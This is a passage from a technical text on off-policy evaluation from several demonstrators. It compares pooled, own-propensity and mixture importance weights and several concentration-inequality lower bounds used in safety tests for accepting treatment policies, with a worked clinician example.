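A demonstrator whose habits change behaves like several demonstrators under one name. Suppose a clinician plays L with probability 0.9 until June and 0.1 afterwards. A single model fitted to the clinician's whole year gives L a probability of 0.5. In the running example, the weight for LL under this model is 4 and the estimate is 0.82, which has the same error as the pooled model's estimate.

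Software changes in the same way. Huh and Seo list successive versions of a production policy as a common source of data from several demonstrators, and *Off-policy Learning for Multiple Loggers* (2019) notes that most online systems update their policies frequently. A company can log the version number with each decision, but to account for changes in a clinician's habits, the evaluator has to add the date to the propensity model or divide the records into periods.

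Dividing the records into periods works reasonably well for gradual drift over short trajectories. If the clinician's probability of L rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 over a year, a single model makes the always-L estimate 21% too high at two steps. With a separate model for each quarter, the estimate is 3% too high using own-propensity weights and 1% too high using mixture weights. At ten steps, the estimate is 26% too high with the mixture of four quarters and too high by a factor of about 36 with a single model. Shorter periods reduce this error but leave fewer records for fitting each model.

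Skill and case mix can also change over time. If A has become better at L with practice, outcomes recorded in January reflect less skill than A would bring to the policy now, and a correct January propensity doesn't adjust for that difference.

### How much real demonstrators differ

The multi-demonstrator experiments described so far used trained classifiers, blended policies or simulators, so the researchers decided how much the demonstrators differed. These experiments can't show how much two clinicians or two robot operators differ in practice, or how much of any difference comes from the cases they see.

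Lee and colleagues provide some evidence from real data, although their clusters are schools rather than demonstrators. They estimated the effect of center-based preschool on kindergarten mathematics scores, using children from 778 American schools. The share of children who had attended such a preschool was below 30% in some schools and above 80% in others. Among regions, the West had the lowest attendance (60%) and the lowest average score (26.0), and the Midwest had the highest of both (73% and 28.9). The 2.9-point gap in scores is modest compared with the standard deviation within each region, which is about 9 points. If a propensity model ignores such differences, the estimated effect of preschool can include advantages that come from the area.

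Many schools had too few children in the sample for a separate model. Lee and colleagues therefore grouped schools with similar preschool attendance and fitted one model per group. In their simulations, this reduced the bias from hidden school-level factors more than any other grouping they tried. Grouping schools at random, or by their recorded characteristics, was no better than pooling all the schools. A hospital with many clinicians but few charts for each could group them by how often they raise the dose.

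Grouping deals only with hidden factors that all the children in a school share. Lee and colleagues assume that no unrecorded difference between individual children affects both preschool attendance and scores. This assumption would be hard to defend for clinicians who respond to what they see at the bedside.

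## Validity and tightness of the lower confidence bound

A lower bound should be valid, meaning it exceeds the true value no more often than the stated error rate allows, and tight, meaning it lies close to that value. Tightness depends on the number of records and the spread of the importance-weighted returns. If wrong propensities change the expected value of these returns, the concentration inequality bounds the changed value instead of the true one, and the lower bound may not be valid.

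For the always-L target, the average computed with pooled weights converges to 0.82 instead of 0.50, so a bound based on it also approaches 0.82 as data accumulate. With fewer than about 160 records, the allowance for chance is larger than the bias, and a typical 95% bound lies below 0.50. With more records, it lies above 0.50, and further data make this error more likely. A pooled bound can therefore be correct in a small pilot study but too high on the full data set.

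### Four inequalities and their conditions

Let $X_i$ be the importance-weighted return of record $i$, let $\bar X$ be the average over $n$ records, and let $b$ be the largest value that any $X_i$ could take. *Hoeffding's inequality* gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\pi)\ge\bar X-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

It uses nothing about the data except their average. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, derived a bound that also uses the sample variance $S^2$. Thomas and colleagues state it for weighted returns as

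$$V(\pi)\ge\bar X-\sqrt{\frac{2S^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

The range $b$ is now divided by roughly $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$, so a large possible weight loosens the bound less, though it still loosens it a great deal when $b$ is in the billions.

*Anderson's inequality* avoids $b$ altogether. It sorts the weighted returns into $z_1\le\dots\le z_n$, sets $z_0=0$, and lowers the average by assuming that the observed distribution understates the share of small values:

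$$V(\pi)\ge z_n-\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(z_{i+1}-z_i)\min\left\{1,\;\frac in+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}\right\}$$

This bound depends on the largest observed value, not the largest possible one, but it requires all the weighted returns to have the same distribution. Own-propensity weights from several demonstrators break this condition even when every propensity is exact, because records from demonstrators A and B have weights of different sizes. Hoeffding's inequality and the Maurer–Pontil inequality require independence but not identical distributions.

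Thomas and colleagues wanted a bound that doesn't depend on $b$ and still accepts records from several demonstrators. Their Theorem 1 truncates each weighted return at a threshold $c_i$ that the evaluator fixes in advance, and then divides by the threshold, so that $Z_i=\min\{X_i,c_i\}/c_i$ lies between 0 and 1. The bound is

$$V(\pi)\ge\frac{n}{\sum_i 1/c_i}\left[\bar Z-\sqrt{\frac{2S_Z^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}\right]$$

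where $S_Z^2$ is the sample variance of the $Z_i$. The proof has three steps. Truncating a variable from above can only lower its expected value, so if $\mathbb E[X_i]\le V(\pi)$ for every record, then $\mathbb E[Z_i]\le V(\pi)/c_i$. Averaging over the records shows that the expected value of $\bar Z$ is at most $V(\pi)$ times the average of $1/c_i$. Maurer and Pontil's inequality gives a lower bound on the expected value of $\bar Z$, and dividing by the average of $1/c_i$ turns it into a lower bound on $V(\pi)$.

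Thomas and colleagues compared the four bounds on the 100,000 mountain-car trajectories described earlier, whose average weighted return was 0.191.

| Inequality | Range it depends on | Records from several demonstrators | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest possible value | Allowed | −5,831,000 |
| Maurer and Pontil | Largest possible value | Allowed | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Largest observed value | Not allowed | 0.055 |
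| Theorem 1 | Chosen threshold | Allowed | 0.154 |

All four bounds are valid, but the two negative ones are uninformative because no return can be below 0. The best threshold for Theorem 1 was around 100, although the largest observed value was about 316. A lower threshold reduces the average too much, while a higher one loosens the bound by increasing the range of the truncated values.

The evaluator must choose the threshold without looking at the records used to compute the bound. Thomas and colleagues use one twentieth of the data to predict which threshold will give the highest bound on the other nineteen twentieths, then compute the bound on those. When there are several demonstrators, they split each one's records in this proportion. They use a single threshold for all demonstrators to keep the choice simple, and never set it below 1 because the true value cannot exceed 1.

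### The running example with 1,000 records

Suppose A and B contribute 500 trajectories each, and the sample matches its expected composition, with 405 LL records from A and 5 from B. The next table applies Theorem 1 at the 95% level to the always-L target, whose true value is 0.50. Unless otherwise noted, each threshold equals the largest possible weighted return, so nothing is truncated.

| Weights | Average | Deduction for variance | Deduction for range | Lower bound |
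|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.820 | 0.085 | 0.017 | 0.72 |
| Own-propensity, untruncated | 0.500 | 0.303 | 0.431 | −0.23 |
| Own-propensity, one common threshold | 0.253 | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.22 |
| Own-propensity, one threshold per demonstrator | 0.500 | 0.052 | 0.011 | 0.44 |
| Mixture | 0.500 | 0.052 | 0.011 | 0.44 |
| A's 500 records alone | 0.500 | 0.029 | 0.011 | 0.46 |

The pooled bound is the highest, and it is the only one that exceeds the true value. An evaluator who picked the method with the highest bound would therefore pick the pooled one.

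Without truncation, own-propensity weights give a useless bound because B's five LL records have weighted returns of 50. The best common threshold is about 0.62, the weighted return of an LL record from A. Truncating there removes the long tail, but it also removes almost all of the contribution from B's records, which make up half of the average. The threshold of at least 1 that Thomas and colleagues require also gives a bound of 0.22.

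Separate thresholds of 0.62 for A and 50 for B double the bound to 0.44. Theorem 1 weights each record in proportion to $1/c_i$, so B's high threshold also gives its records little influence. A's share of the estimate becomes 98.8% and B's 1.2%, the same as under the balance heuristic, so the result equals the mixture bound exactly. The two bounds would differ for a target that produces several trajectories, because a constant threshold can't favour A on some of them and B on others.

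Finding the right threshold for B from preliminary data would be difficult, because one twentieth of B's records is only 25, and there is a 78% chance that none of them is LL. An evaluator who knows the propensities can calculate the largest weight instead.

A's records alone give a slightly tighter bound than the mixture, even though the two estimates have almost the same true variance. This is because Theorem 1 uses the sample variance of all 1,000 values together, and with mixture weights A's values are mostly 1.22 and B's are mostly 0. That difference between demonstrators increases the sample variance, but it adds no uncertainty to the estimate when the number of records from each is fixed. The older Bernstein inequality, which uses the true variance instead of $S^2$, would give a bound of about 0.47 for the mixture if the evaluator could supply the variance within each demonstrator's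 records.

Hoeffding's inequality gives lower bounds of 0.45 for the mixture and 0.47 for A alone. Both are slightly higher than the bounds from Theorem 1 because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require a variance estimate and no mixture weight in this example is much larger than the others. With untruncated own-propensity weights, Hoeffding's bound is −0.87. The extra terms in Theorem 1 are useful when a few possible weights are very large, as is usual over long horizons.

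Mixture weights also limit the range directly, because their denominator is at least $\rho_k P_k(\tau)$ for every demonstrator $k$. A mixture weight therefore cannot exceed any demonstrator's own-propensity weight for the same trajectory divided by $\rho_k$. If one demonstrator's weights stay small, all the mixture weights stay small, even when another demonstrator's large weights would produce a long tail under own-propensity weighting.

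### Averages that differ between demonstrators

Theorem 1 requires that each record's weighted return have an expected value of at most $V(\pi)$. Own-propensity weights satisfy this, but mixture weights under fixed allocation do not. In the running example, mixture-weighted returns average about 0.988 for A's records and about 0.012 for B's.

The bound of 0.44 for the mixture is still valid because it uses one common threshold. If every $c_i$ equals $c$, the proof needs only the average of the expected values to be at most $V(\pi)$, and the mixture meets that weaker condition. With different thresholds, records count in proportion to $1/c_i$, and the resulting average is no longer the one that equals $V(\pi)$.

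Suppose an evaluator keeps the threshold of 1.22 for A's mixture-weighted returns but raises B's. Only the five LL records among B's returns reach 1.22, so a higher threshold truncates nothing and steadily reduces B's influence. As B's threshold grows, the supposed lower bound approaches 0.86. A search for the thresholds that maximize the bound would raise B's threshold in the same way. Separate thresholds therefore improve the bound for own-propensity weights but invalidate it for mixture weights.

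The shares in the mixture's denominator must also match the records used to compute the bound. Suppose the hospital keeps the newest 800 of its 1,000 records for the safety test, and these include all 500 of A's and 300 of B's. If the weights are computed with shares of one half each, the estimate averages 0.62 instead of 0.50. With the correct shares of 0.625 and 0.375, the weight of an LL record falls from 2.44 to 1.96 and the estimate again averages 0.50. The hospital can avoid this error by splitting each demonstrator's records in the same proportion or by recomputing the shares after the split.

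None of this arises if the demonstrator for each record is chosen at random. Every record is then a draw from the same mixture, so the mixture-weighted returns are identically distributed and all four inequalities apply. In the example, Anderson's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.45.

The correction that Huh and Seo add to the mixture estimate has a useful side effect here. Their coefficients satisfy $\sum_kT_{jk}\alpha_k=c_j$, where $c_j$ is the average mixture-weighted return of demonstrator $j$'s records. The correction changes that average by $\sum_k\alpha_k-\sum_kT_{jk}\alpha_k$, so the corrected average is

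$$c_j+\sum_k\alpha_k-c_j=\sum_k\alpha_k$$

for every demonstrator. The corrected records from A and from B both average 0.50, and the difference between demonstrators no longer inflates the sample variance. Theorem 1 then gives 0.47, the best figure for this data set among the trajectory-weighted estimates with that theorem. The evaluator has to obtain the coefficients from other data. Estimated coefficients make the averages only approximately equal, so a common threshold remains the safe choice. If some corrected returns can be negative, the evaluator has to add a known constant to all of them before applying the theorem and subtract it afterwards, which widens the range.

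Per-decision weights cause a similar problem. A large weight on a negative reward can make an estimate hugely negative, even if every trajectory's total reward lies between 0 and 1. One can prevent this by subtracting the lowest possible reward from each reward before weighting, then adding the total subtracted back at the end.

### A bound based on the average squared weight

The inequalities so far estimate the spread of the weighted returns from the sample. An alternative is to calculate it from the policies. Papini, Metelli and colleagues (2019), in *Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling*, did this for mixture weights. Their measure of mismatch is the exponentiated second-order *Rényi divergence*, which is simply the average squared weight:

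$$d_2=\sum_\tau\frac{P_\pi(\tau)^2}{P_{\text{mix}}(\tau)}=\mathbb E_{\text{mix}}\big[w_{\text{mix}}(\tau)^2\big]$$

It equals 1 when the target behaves exactly like the mixture, and the variance of a randomly drawn record's weight is $d_2-1$. With all returns between 0 and $G_{\max}$, Papini and colleagues show that the variance of the mixture estimate is at most $G_{\max}^2d_2/n$. They then truncate the weights at a level $M$ that grows with the amount of data, which leads to the bound

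$$V(\pi)\ge\frac1n\sum_i\min\{M,w_{\text{mix}}(\tau_i)\}\,G(\tau_i)-\left(\sqrt2+\tfrac13\right)G_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{d_2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},\qquad M=\sqrt{\frac{n\,d_2}{\ln(1/\delta)}}$$

Truncation here applies to the weight, not to the weighted return. It lowers the expected estimate by at most $G_{\max}d_2/M$, which does not invalidate a lower bound. Papini and colleagues also needed an upper bound, because their algorithm explores by running the policy whose upper bound is highest. An upper bound must allow for the truncation bias, which raises the constant from $\sqrt2+\tfrac13$ to $\sqrt2+\tfrac43$.

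For the always-L target, $d_2$ is 1/0.41, or 2.44. With 1,000 records, the truncation level is about 28, far above any weight that occurs. The lower bound is 0.35 if the evaluator knows only that returns cannot exceed 1, and 0.41 if the evaluator knows they cannot exceed 0.60. Theorem 1 gave a higher bound, 0.44, because it uses the actual spread of the weighted returns, while this bound assumes that every return could be as large as possible.

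The average squared own-propensity weight is about 50.6. Using it in place of 2.44 would make the deduction about 4.6 times as large. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (Metelli, Faccio and colleagues, 2018) describes the same quantity through the *effective sample size*, $n/d_2$, which is roughly the number of trajectories from the target that would be equally informative. The 1,000 records are equivalent to about 410 such trajectories with mixture weights and about 20 with own-propensity weights. A's 500 records alone are equivalent to 405.

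The theorem requires only that the average of $w_{\text{mix}}^{1+\varepsilon}$ be finite for some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, so it also covers weights whose average square is infinite. The deduction then shrinks as $n^{-\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}$. With $\varepsilon=1$ this is the usual $1/\sqrt n$, and with $\varepsilon=1/2$ it is $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the deduction takes eight times as much data instead of four. Daoudi and colleagues, who use this bound to decide whether a policy is safe to run, assume that the same finite limit on the divergence holds for every policy the algorithm might consider.

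Infinite moments are a practical concern when actions are continuous. Metelli and colleagues consider policies that choose a dose from a normal distribution. If the target's distribution is wider than the demonstrator's, the weights have no upper limit and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply. Their average square is finite as long as the target's variance is less than twice the demonstrator's. They therefore use Cantelli's inequality, which requires only a finite variance:

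$$V(\pi)\ge\frac1n\sum_iw(\tau_i)\,G(\tau_i)-G_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{(1-\delta)\,d_2}{\delta\,n}}$$

The deduction grows with $1/\delta$ rather than $\log(1/\delta)$, so the bound loosens quickly as the allowed error rate shrinks. For A's 500 records and returns of at most 1, the 95% bound is 0.28, compared with 0.35 from the truncated bound. At the 99% level, the bounds are 0.01 and 0.31. *Importance Sampling Techniques for Policy Optimization* (Metelli, Papini and colleagues, 2020) later extended the approach to per-decision and multiple importance sampling.

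Calculating $d_2$ for a mixture can be hard, because the sum runs over all trajectories and has a different combination of demonstrators in each denominator. *Policy Optimization as Online Learning with Mediator Feedback* (2020) deals with this by computing the divergence between the target and each earlier policy separately. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives one way to combine the separate figures:

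$$d_2(P_\pi\,\|\,P_{\text{mix}})\le\left(\sum_k\frac{\rho_k}{d_2(P_\pi\,\|\,P_k)}\right)^{-1}$$

In the running example, the figures are 1.23 for A and 100 for B, and the formula gives exactly 2.44. The formula is looser when demonstrators complement each other. With two types of patient, where A resembles the target on one type and B on the other, it gives 5.56, while the true figure is 2. Using 5.56 in the bound keeps it valid but loses much of the improvement from using the mixture. On a hospital ward, even the separate figures depend on how patients respond, so an evaluator would have to replace them with a worst case over states at every step.

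### Allowing for errors in fitted propensities

All of these guarantees assume that the evaluator knows the denominators of the importance weights. If the true probability of each recorded action can be up to 1.05 times the fitted one, then over 20 steps an importance weight can be too large by a factor of 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65. The expected weighted return can be too large by the same factor, and applying an inequality to the weighted returns will not reveal this error.

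A valid bound must allow for this possibility. If the evaluator is certain that the 5% limit holds, dividing the bound by 2.65 is enough, but this makes the bound much looser. Even with unlimited data and exactly correct propensities, a target with a true value of 0.80 cannot receive a bound above 0.30. Establishing the limit also takes data. Estimating a probability of 0.9 to within a 5% relative error with 95% confidence takes about 170 recorded decisions, and a probability of 0.1 takes about 14,000.

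Dividing every weight by the same worst-case factor makes the bound looser than necessary when some probabilities are better known than others. The evaluator can instead use an upper confidence limit on each probability in the denominator. Larger denominators make the weights smaller, and since returns are never negative, the expected weighted return stays at or below $V(\pi)$ whenever all the limits hold. If the probability that at least one limit fails is at most $\delta_1$, and the concentration inequality fails with probability at most $\delta_2$, the final bound is valid with probability at least $1-\delta_1-\delta_2$.

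In the running example, suppose the evaluator uses half of the trajectories to fit the propensities and half to compute the bound. Each demonstrator then has 500 decisions for fitting. If A chooses L in 90% of these decisions and B in 10%, the upper limits on the probability of L are about 0.93 for A and 0.14 for B. Together these limits use half of the 5% error rate. The denominator for LL rises from 0.41 to 0.44, and the mixture bound falls to 0.37, from 0.44 with known propensities. Most of this drop comes from halving the data and the error rate rather than from the larger denominator.

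B's limit of 0.14 is 40% above the true value, but it raises the mixture's denominator for LL by only about 1%. If every demonstrator rarely chose an action that matters to the target policy, the limits would remain wide and the bound would fall as a result.

The same idea can make a pooled bound valid. The pooled estimate counts each trajectory $\kappa(\tau)$ times, so dividing the bound by the largest possible $\kappa$ corrects it. In the example, the largest $\kappa$ is 1.64, and 0.72/1.64 is 0.44, the same as the mixture bound. But calculating $\kappa$ requires the average probability of whole trajectories, and an evaluator who has that can use mixture weights instead. Without labels or a history-based model, there is no obvious way to know how large the correction should be.

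Fitting the propensities on the same records used to compute the bound violates the independence that all of the inequalities above require, because each weighted return then depends on every other record through the fitted model. Such fitting does reduce variance in large samples, but these finite-sample bounds can't use that reduction. Fitting on separate records restores independence. The evaluator can split the records into two folds, use the propensities fitted on each fold to compute a bound on the other with an error rate of $\delta/2$, and average the two bounds.

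Common precautions against extreme weights are not always conservative. Raising a very small fitted probability to a floor lowers the weights and is conservative. Blending every fitted distribution with 1% uniform choice also lowers the high probabilities, which can raise weights. For example, A's probability of L falls from 0.90 to 0.896, so A's own weight for an all-L trajectory rises by about 1% over two steps and 9% over twenty.

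### Student's t-test and the bootstrap

Theorem 1 holds for any distribution of nonnegative weighted returns, so its bound must be low enough to cover distributions much worse than the actual one. In their paper on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues consider two approximate alternatives that usually give higher bounds. The *t-test* treats the average weighted return as normally distributed, an assumption that becomes accurate as records accumulate. The *bootstrap* repeatedly resamples the recorded weighted returns with replacement and estimates the uncertainty from the spread of the resampled averages. Thomas and colleagues use 2,000 resamples and the BCa version, which adjusts for bias and skew.

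They call an algorithm *semi-safe* if it would be safe except for a false but reasonable assumption of this kind. To see how much the assumptions matter, they drew between 20 and 2,000 values from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail like that of weighted returns, and computed 95% lower bounds on its mean in 100,000 trials for each sample size. The concentration inequality never produced a bound above the true mean. The t-test's error rate was below the allowed 5% in small samples and approached 5% in large ones. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% throughout. These results are encouraging, but a gamma distribution is much better behaved than the products of ratios that arise over long horizons, and neither the t-test nor the bootstrap guarantees its error rate.

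For the 1,000 records in the running example, the t-test gives 0.47 with mixture weights and 0.32 with own-propensity weights. The own-propensity bound is more cautious than it appears, exceeding the true value in only about 1.5% of samples instead of 5%. This is because B's five LL records contribute half of the average, and when chance produces more of them, the sample variance rises too. With pooled weights the t-test gives 0.77. This bound is wrong even though the normality assumption is quite accurate there, because that assumption concerns the shape of the distribution and not its centre.

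With several demonstrators, the evaluator should resample within each demonstrator's records. A bootstrap that draws from all 1,000 records at once will include more of A's records in some samples and more of B's in others. If each demonstrator contributed a fixed number of records, this adds variation that the actual sampling did not have, which makes the mixture bound lower than necessary. The shares in the denominator also no longer match the sample. Drawing 500 of A's records and 500 of B's each time avoids both problems. The corresponding normal approximation, with the variance computed within demonstrators, gives a bound of 0.48 instead of 0.47.

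When the propensities come from a fitted model, refitting the model in every bootstrap sample lets the bound reflect the sampling error in the fit, but does not show whether the model has the wrong form. For example, refitting a pooled state-only model 2,000 times would give estimates clustered around 0.82.

*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) applies the bootstrap to a learned model of the environment. Each bootstrap sample gives a new model, and simulating the target policy in that model gives a new value estimate. The calculation uses no propensities, so it doesn't matter which demonstrator took which action, provided the state contains everything that affects the outcome. The paper also bootstraps a weighted doubly robust estimate, which uses the model only to reduce the variance of importance sampling. In tests on the mountain car and CliffWorld tasks, both methods needed far less data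 than bootstrapped importance sampling.

The model-based version shares a weakness with pooled propensities. If the true environment lies outside the class of models the evaluator fits, the estimate converges to a wrong value and the bootstrap samples cluster around that value. The paper tests this by fitting polynomial features that could not represent CliffWorld's linear dynamics. When averaging bounds from repeated trials, it also leaves out those above the true value, as other comparisons of bounds should, because false bounds raise the average and would make an unreliable method appear tighter.

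### Bounds for self-normalized and smoothed estimates

The inequalities above do not cover self-normalized estimates, because these are biased. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derived a finite-sample bound for them. For single decisions, with probability at least $1-2e^{-x}$ for any $x\ge2$,

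$$V(\pi)\ge B\,\big(\hat V_{\text{SN}}-\epsilon\big)_+-\sqrt{\frac{x}{2n}}$$

where the subscript $+$ replaces a negative number by zero. The term $\epsilon$ allows for the variability of the normalized weights. The last term allows for chance in which patients happen to be in the data, and at the 95% level with 1,000 records it is 0.043.

The factor $B$, between 0 and 1, corrects for the bias. It compares $n$ with the sum of the weights after leaving out the largest one, averaged over the actions the demonstrator might have taken for the same patients. $B$ is 1 when the target and the demonstrator are identical. If a few heavy weights dominate, leaving one out makes the sum much smaller, which lowers $B$ and so reduces the whole estimate. Multiplying by $B$ gave a significantly tighter bound than an earlier version that subtracted an allowance for bias.

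The evaluator computes $B$ and $\epsilon$ by simulation, drawing new actions from the demonstrator's policy for every recorded patient. This requires knowing the policy's probabilities for all actions, not just the recorded ones. The theorem also assumes that exactly one action per patient earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. This assumption fits classification data, where the bound gave tighter intervals and better policy choices than its competitors, but not medicine, where two doses may both work and the same dose may work only sometimes. Kuzborskij and colleagues treat a single known behavior policy, so extending the bound to several demonstrators would require a further argument.

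Another approach reduces large weighted returns gradually instead of cutting them off at a threshold. For any $\lambda>0$ fixed in advance,

$$V(\pi)\ge\frac1{\lambda n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^n\ln(1+\lambda X_i)-\ln\frac1\delta\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof is short. Because the records are independent, the product of the terms $1+\lambda X_i$ has an expected value of $\prod_i(1+\lambda\,\mathbb E[X_i])$, which is at most $e^{\lambda\sum_i\mathbb E[X_i]}$. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds its expected value by a factor of $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda n$ gives the result, as long as the expected values add up to no more than $nV(\pi)$.

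This smoothed bound does not require the weighted returns to be bounded above or identically distributed. It also depends only on the sum of the expected values, so mixture weights under fixed allocation meet its condition. For the running example, it gives 0.44 with mixture weights and $\lambda=0.1$. With own-propensity weights and $\lambda=0.05$, it gives 0.31, compared with 0.22 from truncation at a common threshold, because the logarithm keeps part of what B's five large values contribute.

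### Bounds without propensities

Several methods avoid trajectory weights and derive a bound from the relation between the values of successive states. The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the target policy's next action. This equation uses the recorded states, actions and rewards and the target policy's action probabilities, but not the demonstrators' propensities.

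*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) uses the Bellman equation to build a set of plausible value functions. The set contains every function in a chosen class that violates the equation on the recorded data by no more than chance could explain. The lower bound is the smallest policy value implied by any function in the set. The bound is valid if the set contains the true value function with probability at least $1-\delta$. The method does not need a single behavior policy, which the paper notes may not exist when data come from a mix of policies.

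In *CoinDICE*, Dai, Nachum and colleagues (2020) start from a linear program for the value function and apply *empirical likelihood*, which looks for the least favourable reweighting of the records that remains plausible given the data. They prove that the intervals are valid in large samples and, with suitable adjustments, in finite ones. In their benchmarks, the intervals were tighter and more accurate than those of existing methods.

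The running example shows, using visit weights, why these methods can do well with pooled data. Each L has a weight of 2, so a record's weighted return is 1 with two Ls, 0.5 with one, and 0 with none. Theorem 1 with a common threshold of 1 gives a lower bound of 0.45, compared with 0.44 from mixture weights. The evaluator obtains the 0.45 bound from the same unlabeled model that led to the false bound of 0.72. A common threshold is again essential because A's records average 0.90 and B's average 0.10.

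However, if the recorded state omits something that affects the outcome, an estimate based on visit weights can converge to a value that is too high, as it did earlier for the target that flips a coin and then plays L. A bound built on those weights will then converge to the same wrong value. Methods that search over a class of value functions must also assume that the class contains the true one. A richer class makes this more plausible but also admits more functions that fit the data, which lowers the bound.

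## Which policies pass the safety test

The choice of denominator affects patients once a hospital uses the lower bound to accept or reject a policy. In the running example with 1,000 records, the always-L target should fail because its value, 0.50, is below the required 0.55. It passes only with the pooled bound, which is 0.72. The pooled estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.02 at this sample size, so the pooled test would accept the target in practically every data set, although its stated error rate is 5%.

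### Searching for a candidate

An evaluator usually has many possible policies to choose from. The improvement procedure by Thomas and colleagues picks one of them in four steps:

1. Put one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and four fifths in a test set.
2. For each policy the search considers, use the training set to predict the lower bound that the test set will give. The prediction takes the mean and variance from the training set, but it uses the size of the test set when it calculates the deductions.
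3. Choose the policy with the highest score $f(\pi)$, defined below, as the candidate.
4. Apply the safety test to the candidate once, using the test set.

With $\hat L(\pi)$ for the predicted bound, $\hat V_{\text{SN}}(\pi)$ for the self-normalized estimate and $\rho_-$ for the required level, the score is

$$f(\pi)=\begin{cases}\hat V_{\text{SN}}(\pi)&\text{if }\hat L(\pi)\ge\rho_-\\ \hat L(\pi)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

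The search selects the policy with the highest estimated value among those predicted to pass the safety test. If none are predicted to pass, it selects the one with the highest predicted bound. The self-normalized estimate is biased, but it only guides the search, so its bias cannot invalidate the test.

With few trajectories, the search tends to find a policy that does very well on the training set and then fails the safety test. To limit this, Thomas and colleagues search only blends of a new policy and the initial one. In an equal blend, if the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4, the candidate must take it with probability between 0.2 and 0.7. They choose the proportions by cross-validation on the training set.

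In the mountain-car experiments, the required level was the initial policy's estimated performance, and the error rate was 5%. With the concentration inequality, no policy change passed the test at 50 trajectories. Improvements passed with 900 trajectories, or with 400 when cross-validation limited the search. The bootstrap needed the least data, and with 5,000 trajectories all three kinds of bound led to an optimal policy.

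Thomas and colleagues also repeated the procedure in a loop they call Daedalus, which runs each accepted policy to collect more data. After 200 mountain-car trajectories, the single search reached a normalized return of about 0.6 with the t-test or the bootstrap, while the loop reached between 0.7 and 0.86. The loop does better because each accepted policy produces data closer to what the next candidate would produce. The researchers found no false acceptances in a gridworld or a digital marketing task, and a false acceptance rate below 0.6% in mountain car.

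These results come from conditions that favour own-propensity weights. A program ran every policy with exactly known action probabilities, and each new policy was developed from earlier ones. The experiments also use a version of the loop that reuses old test trajectories, even though their results influenced the choice of later policies. Its guarantee is therefore exact only until the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues accept this because they expect the conservatism of the concentration inequality to far outweigh the error.

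### How a search exploits wrong weights

Held-out data protect the test against candidate policies that scored well by chance, but not against the error from a pooled denominator. LL gets a weight of 4 in both sets, and fitting a separate pooled model to each set doesn't help because both models converge to the same probabilities.

Suppose switching treatments is best for patients, so that a trajectory with one L and one R returns 0.9 and the other two return 0.5. A and B keep their usual habits, and their average return is 0.57. The table shows what a search over three policies would find in the long run.

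| Policy | True value | Pooled estimate | Mixture estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always L | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Always R | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| L, then R | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.90 |

With pooled weights, the search selects one of the two bad policies, which passes the safety test with a few hundred test records. With mixture weights, it selects the good policy, which needs about 1,000 test records to pass.

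A search with pooled weights favors a high product of return and $\kappa(\tau)$, the number of times the estimate counts a trajectory. Over ten steps in the running example, $\kappa$ ranges from 0.006 to 179. Actual returns seldom vary that much, so the search mainly ranks policies by how closely they resemble a single demonstrator.

Sampling errors in fitted propensities cause a milder version of the problem. If the search and the test use the same fitted model, the search can favour actions whose probabilities the model happens to underestimate, and the test repeats the error. Refitting the model on data not used in the search removes this link, though the new model will have its own errors.

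### How much data a good policy needs

The test can also wrongly reject a policy. If L now earns 0.30 and R earns 0.25, the always-L target is worth 0.60 while the demonstrators still average 0.55, so the test should accept the target. The next table gives the number of trajectories at which a typical 95% lower bound reaches 0.55.

| Weights | Theorem 1 | t-test |
|---|---|---|
| Own-propensity, untruncated | 72,000 | 19,000 |
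| Mixture | 2,000 | 560 |
| A's records alone | 470 | 93 |
| Pooled | 130 | 22 |

At these sizes, roughly half of all data sets would pass. The test set needs about 3,000 trajectories for nine in ten data sets to pass with mixture weights and Theorem 1. These figures exclude the fifth of the data that the search uses, so a test set of 2,000 trajectories requires 2,500 in total.

The pooled test accepts the good target soonest, but it also accepts the original target, worth 0.50, after about 210 trajectories. A pass therefore gives the hospital little evidence about which of the two situations it is in.

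Own-propensity weights need so many records because B's rare LL trajectories now have a weighted return of 60. Truncating all records at the same threshold does not help, since any threshold below 50 brings the expected average below 0.55. Using the right threshold for each demonstrator reduces the requirement to 2,000 records, the same as for mixture weights.

If A and B contribute equally, a test set of 940 trajectories contains 470 of A's, so dropping B's records cuts the data requirement by about half. The evaluator must decide whether to drop them using the known policies or the training set, because computing several bounds on the test set and keeping the highest would bring back the problem of multiple tests.

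Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, found a similar problem in mountain car with an estimated behavior policy. Their data came from a partly trained agent that acted randomly 30% of the time. In each of up to ten rounds, they drew 300 new trajectories, trained a policy on 20 and tested it on the rest. Two of the three learning methods produced policies better than the data. Bootstrapped self-normalized importance sampling never detected the improvement, but a model-based bound and a weighted doubly robust bound did. With one learning method, both bounds detected it by the fourth round.

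Radi and colleagues use new data in every round to avoid the problem of multiple comparisons. New data keep each test valid, but the chance of passing at least one bad policy still grows with the number of rounds. If each round's policy were bad and had a 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing in ten rounds would be about 40%. To keep the overall chance below 5% over ten rounds, an evaluator can use an error rate of 0.5% in each round.

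### The level a policy has to beat

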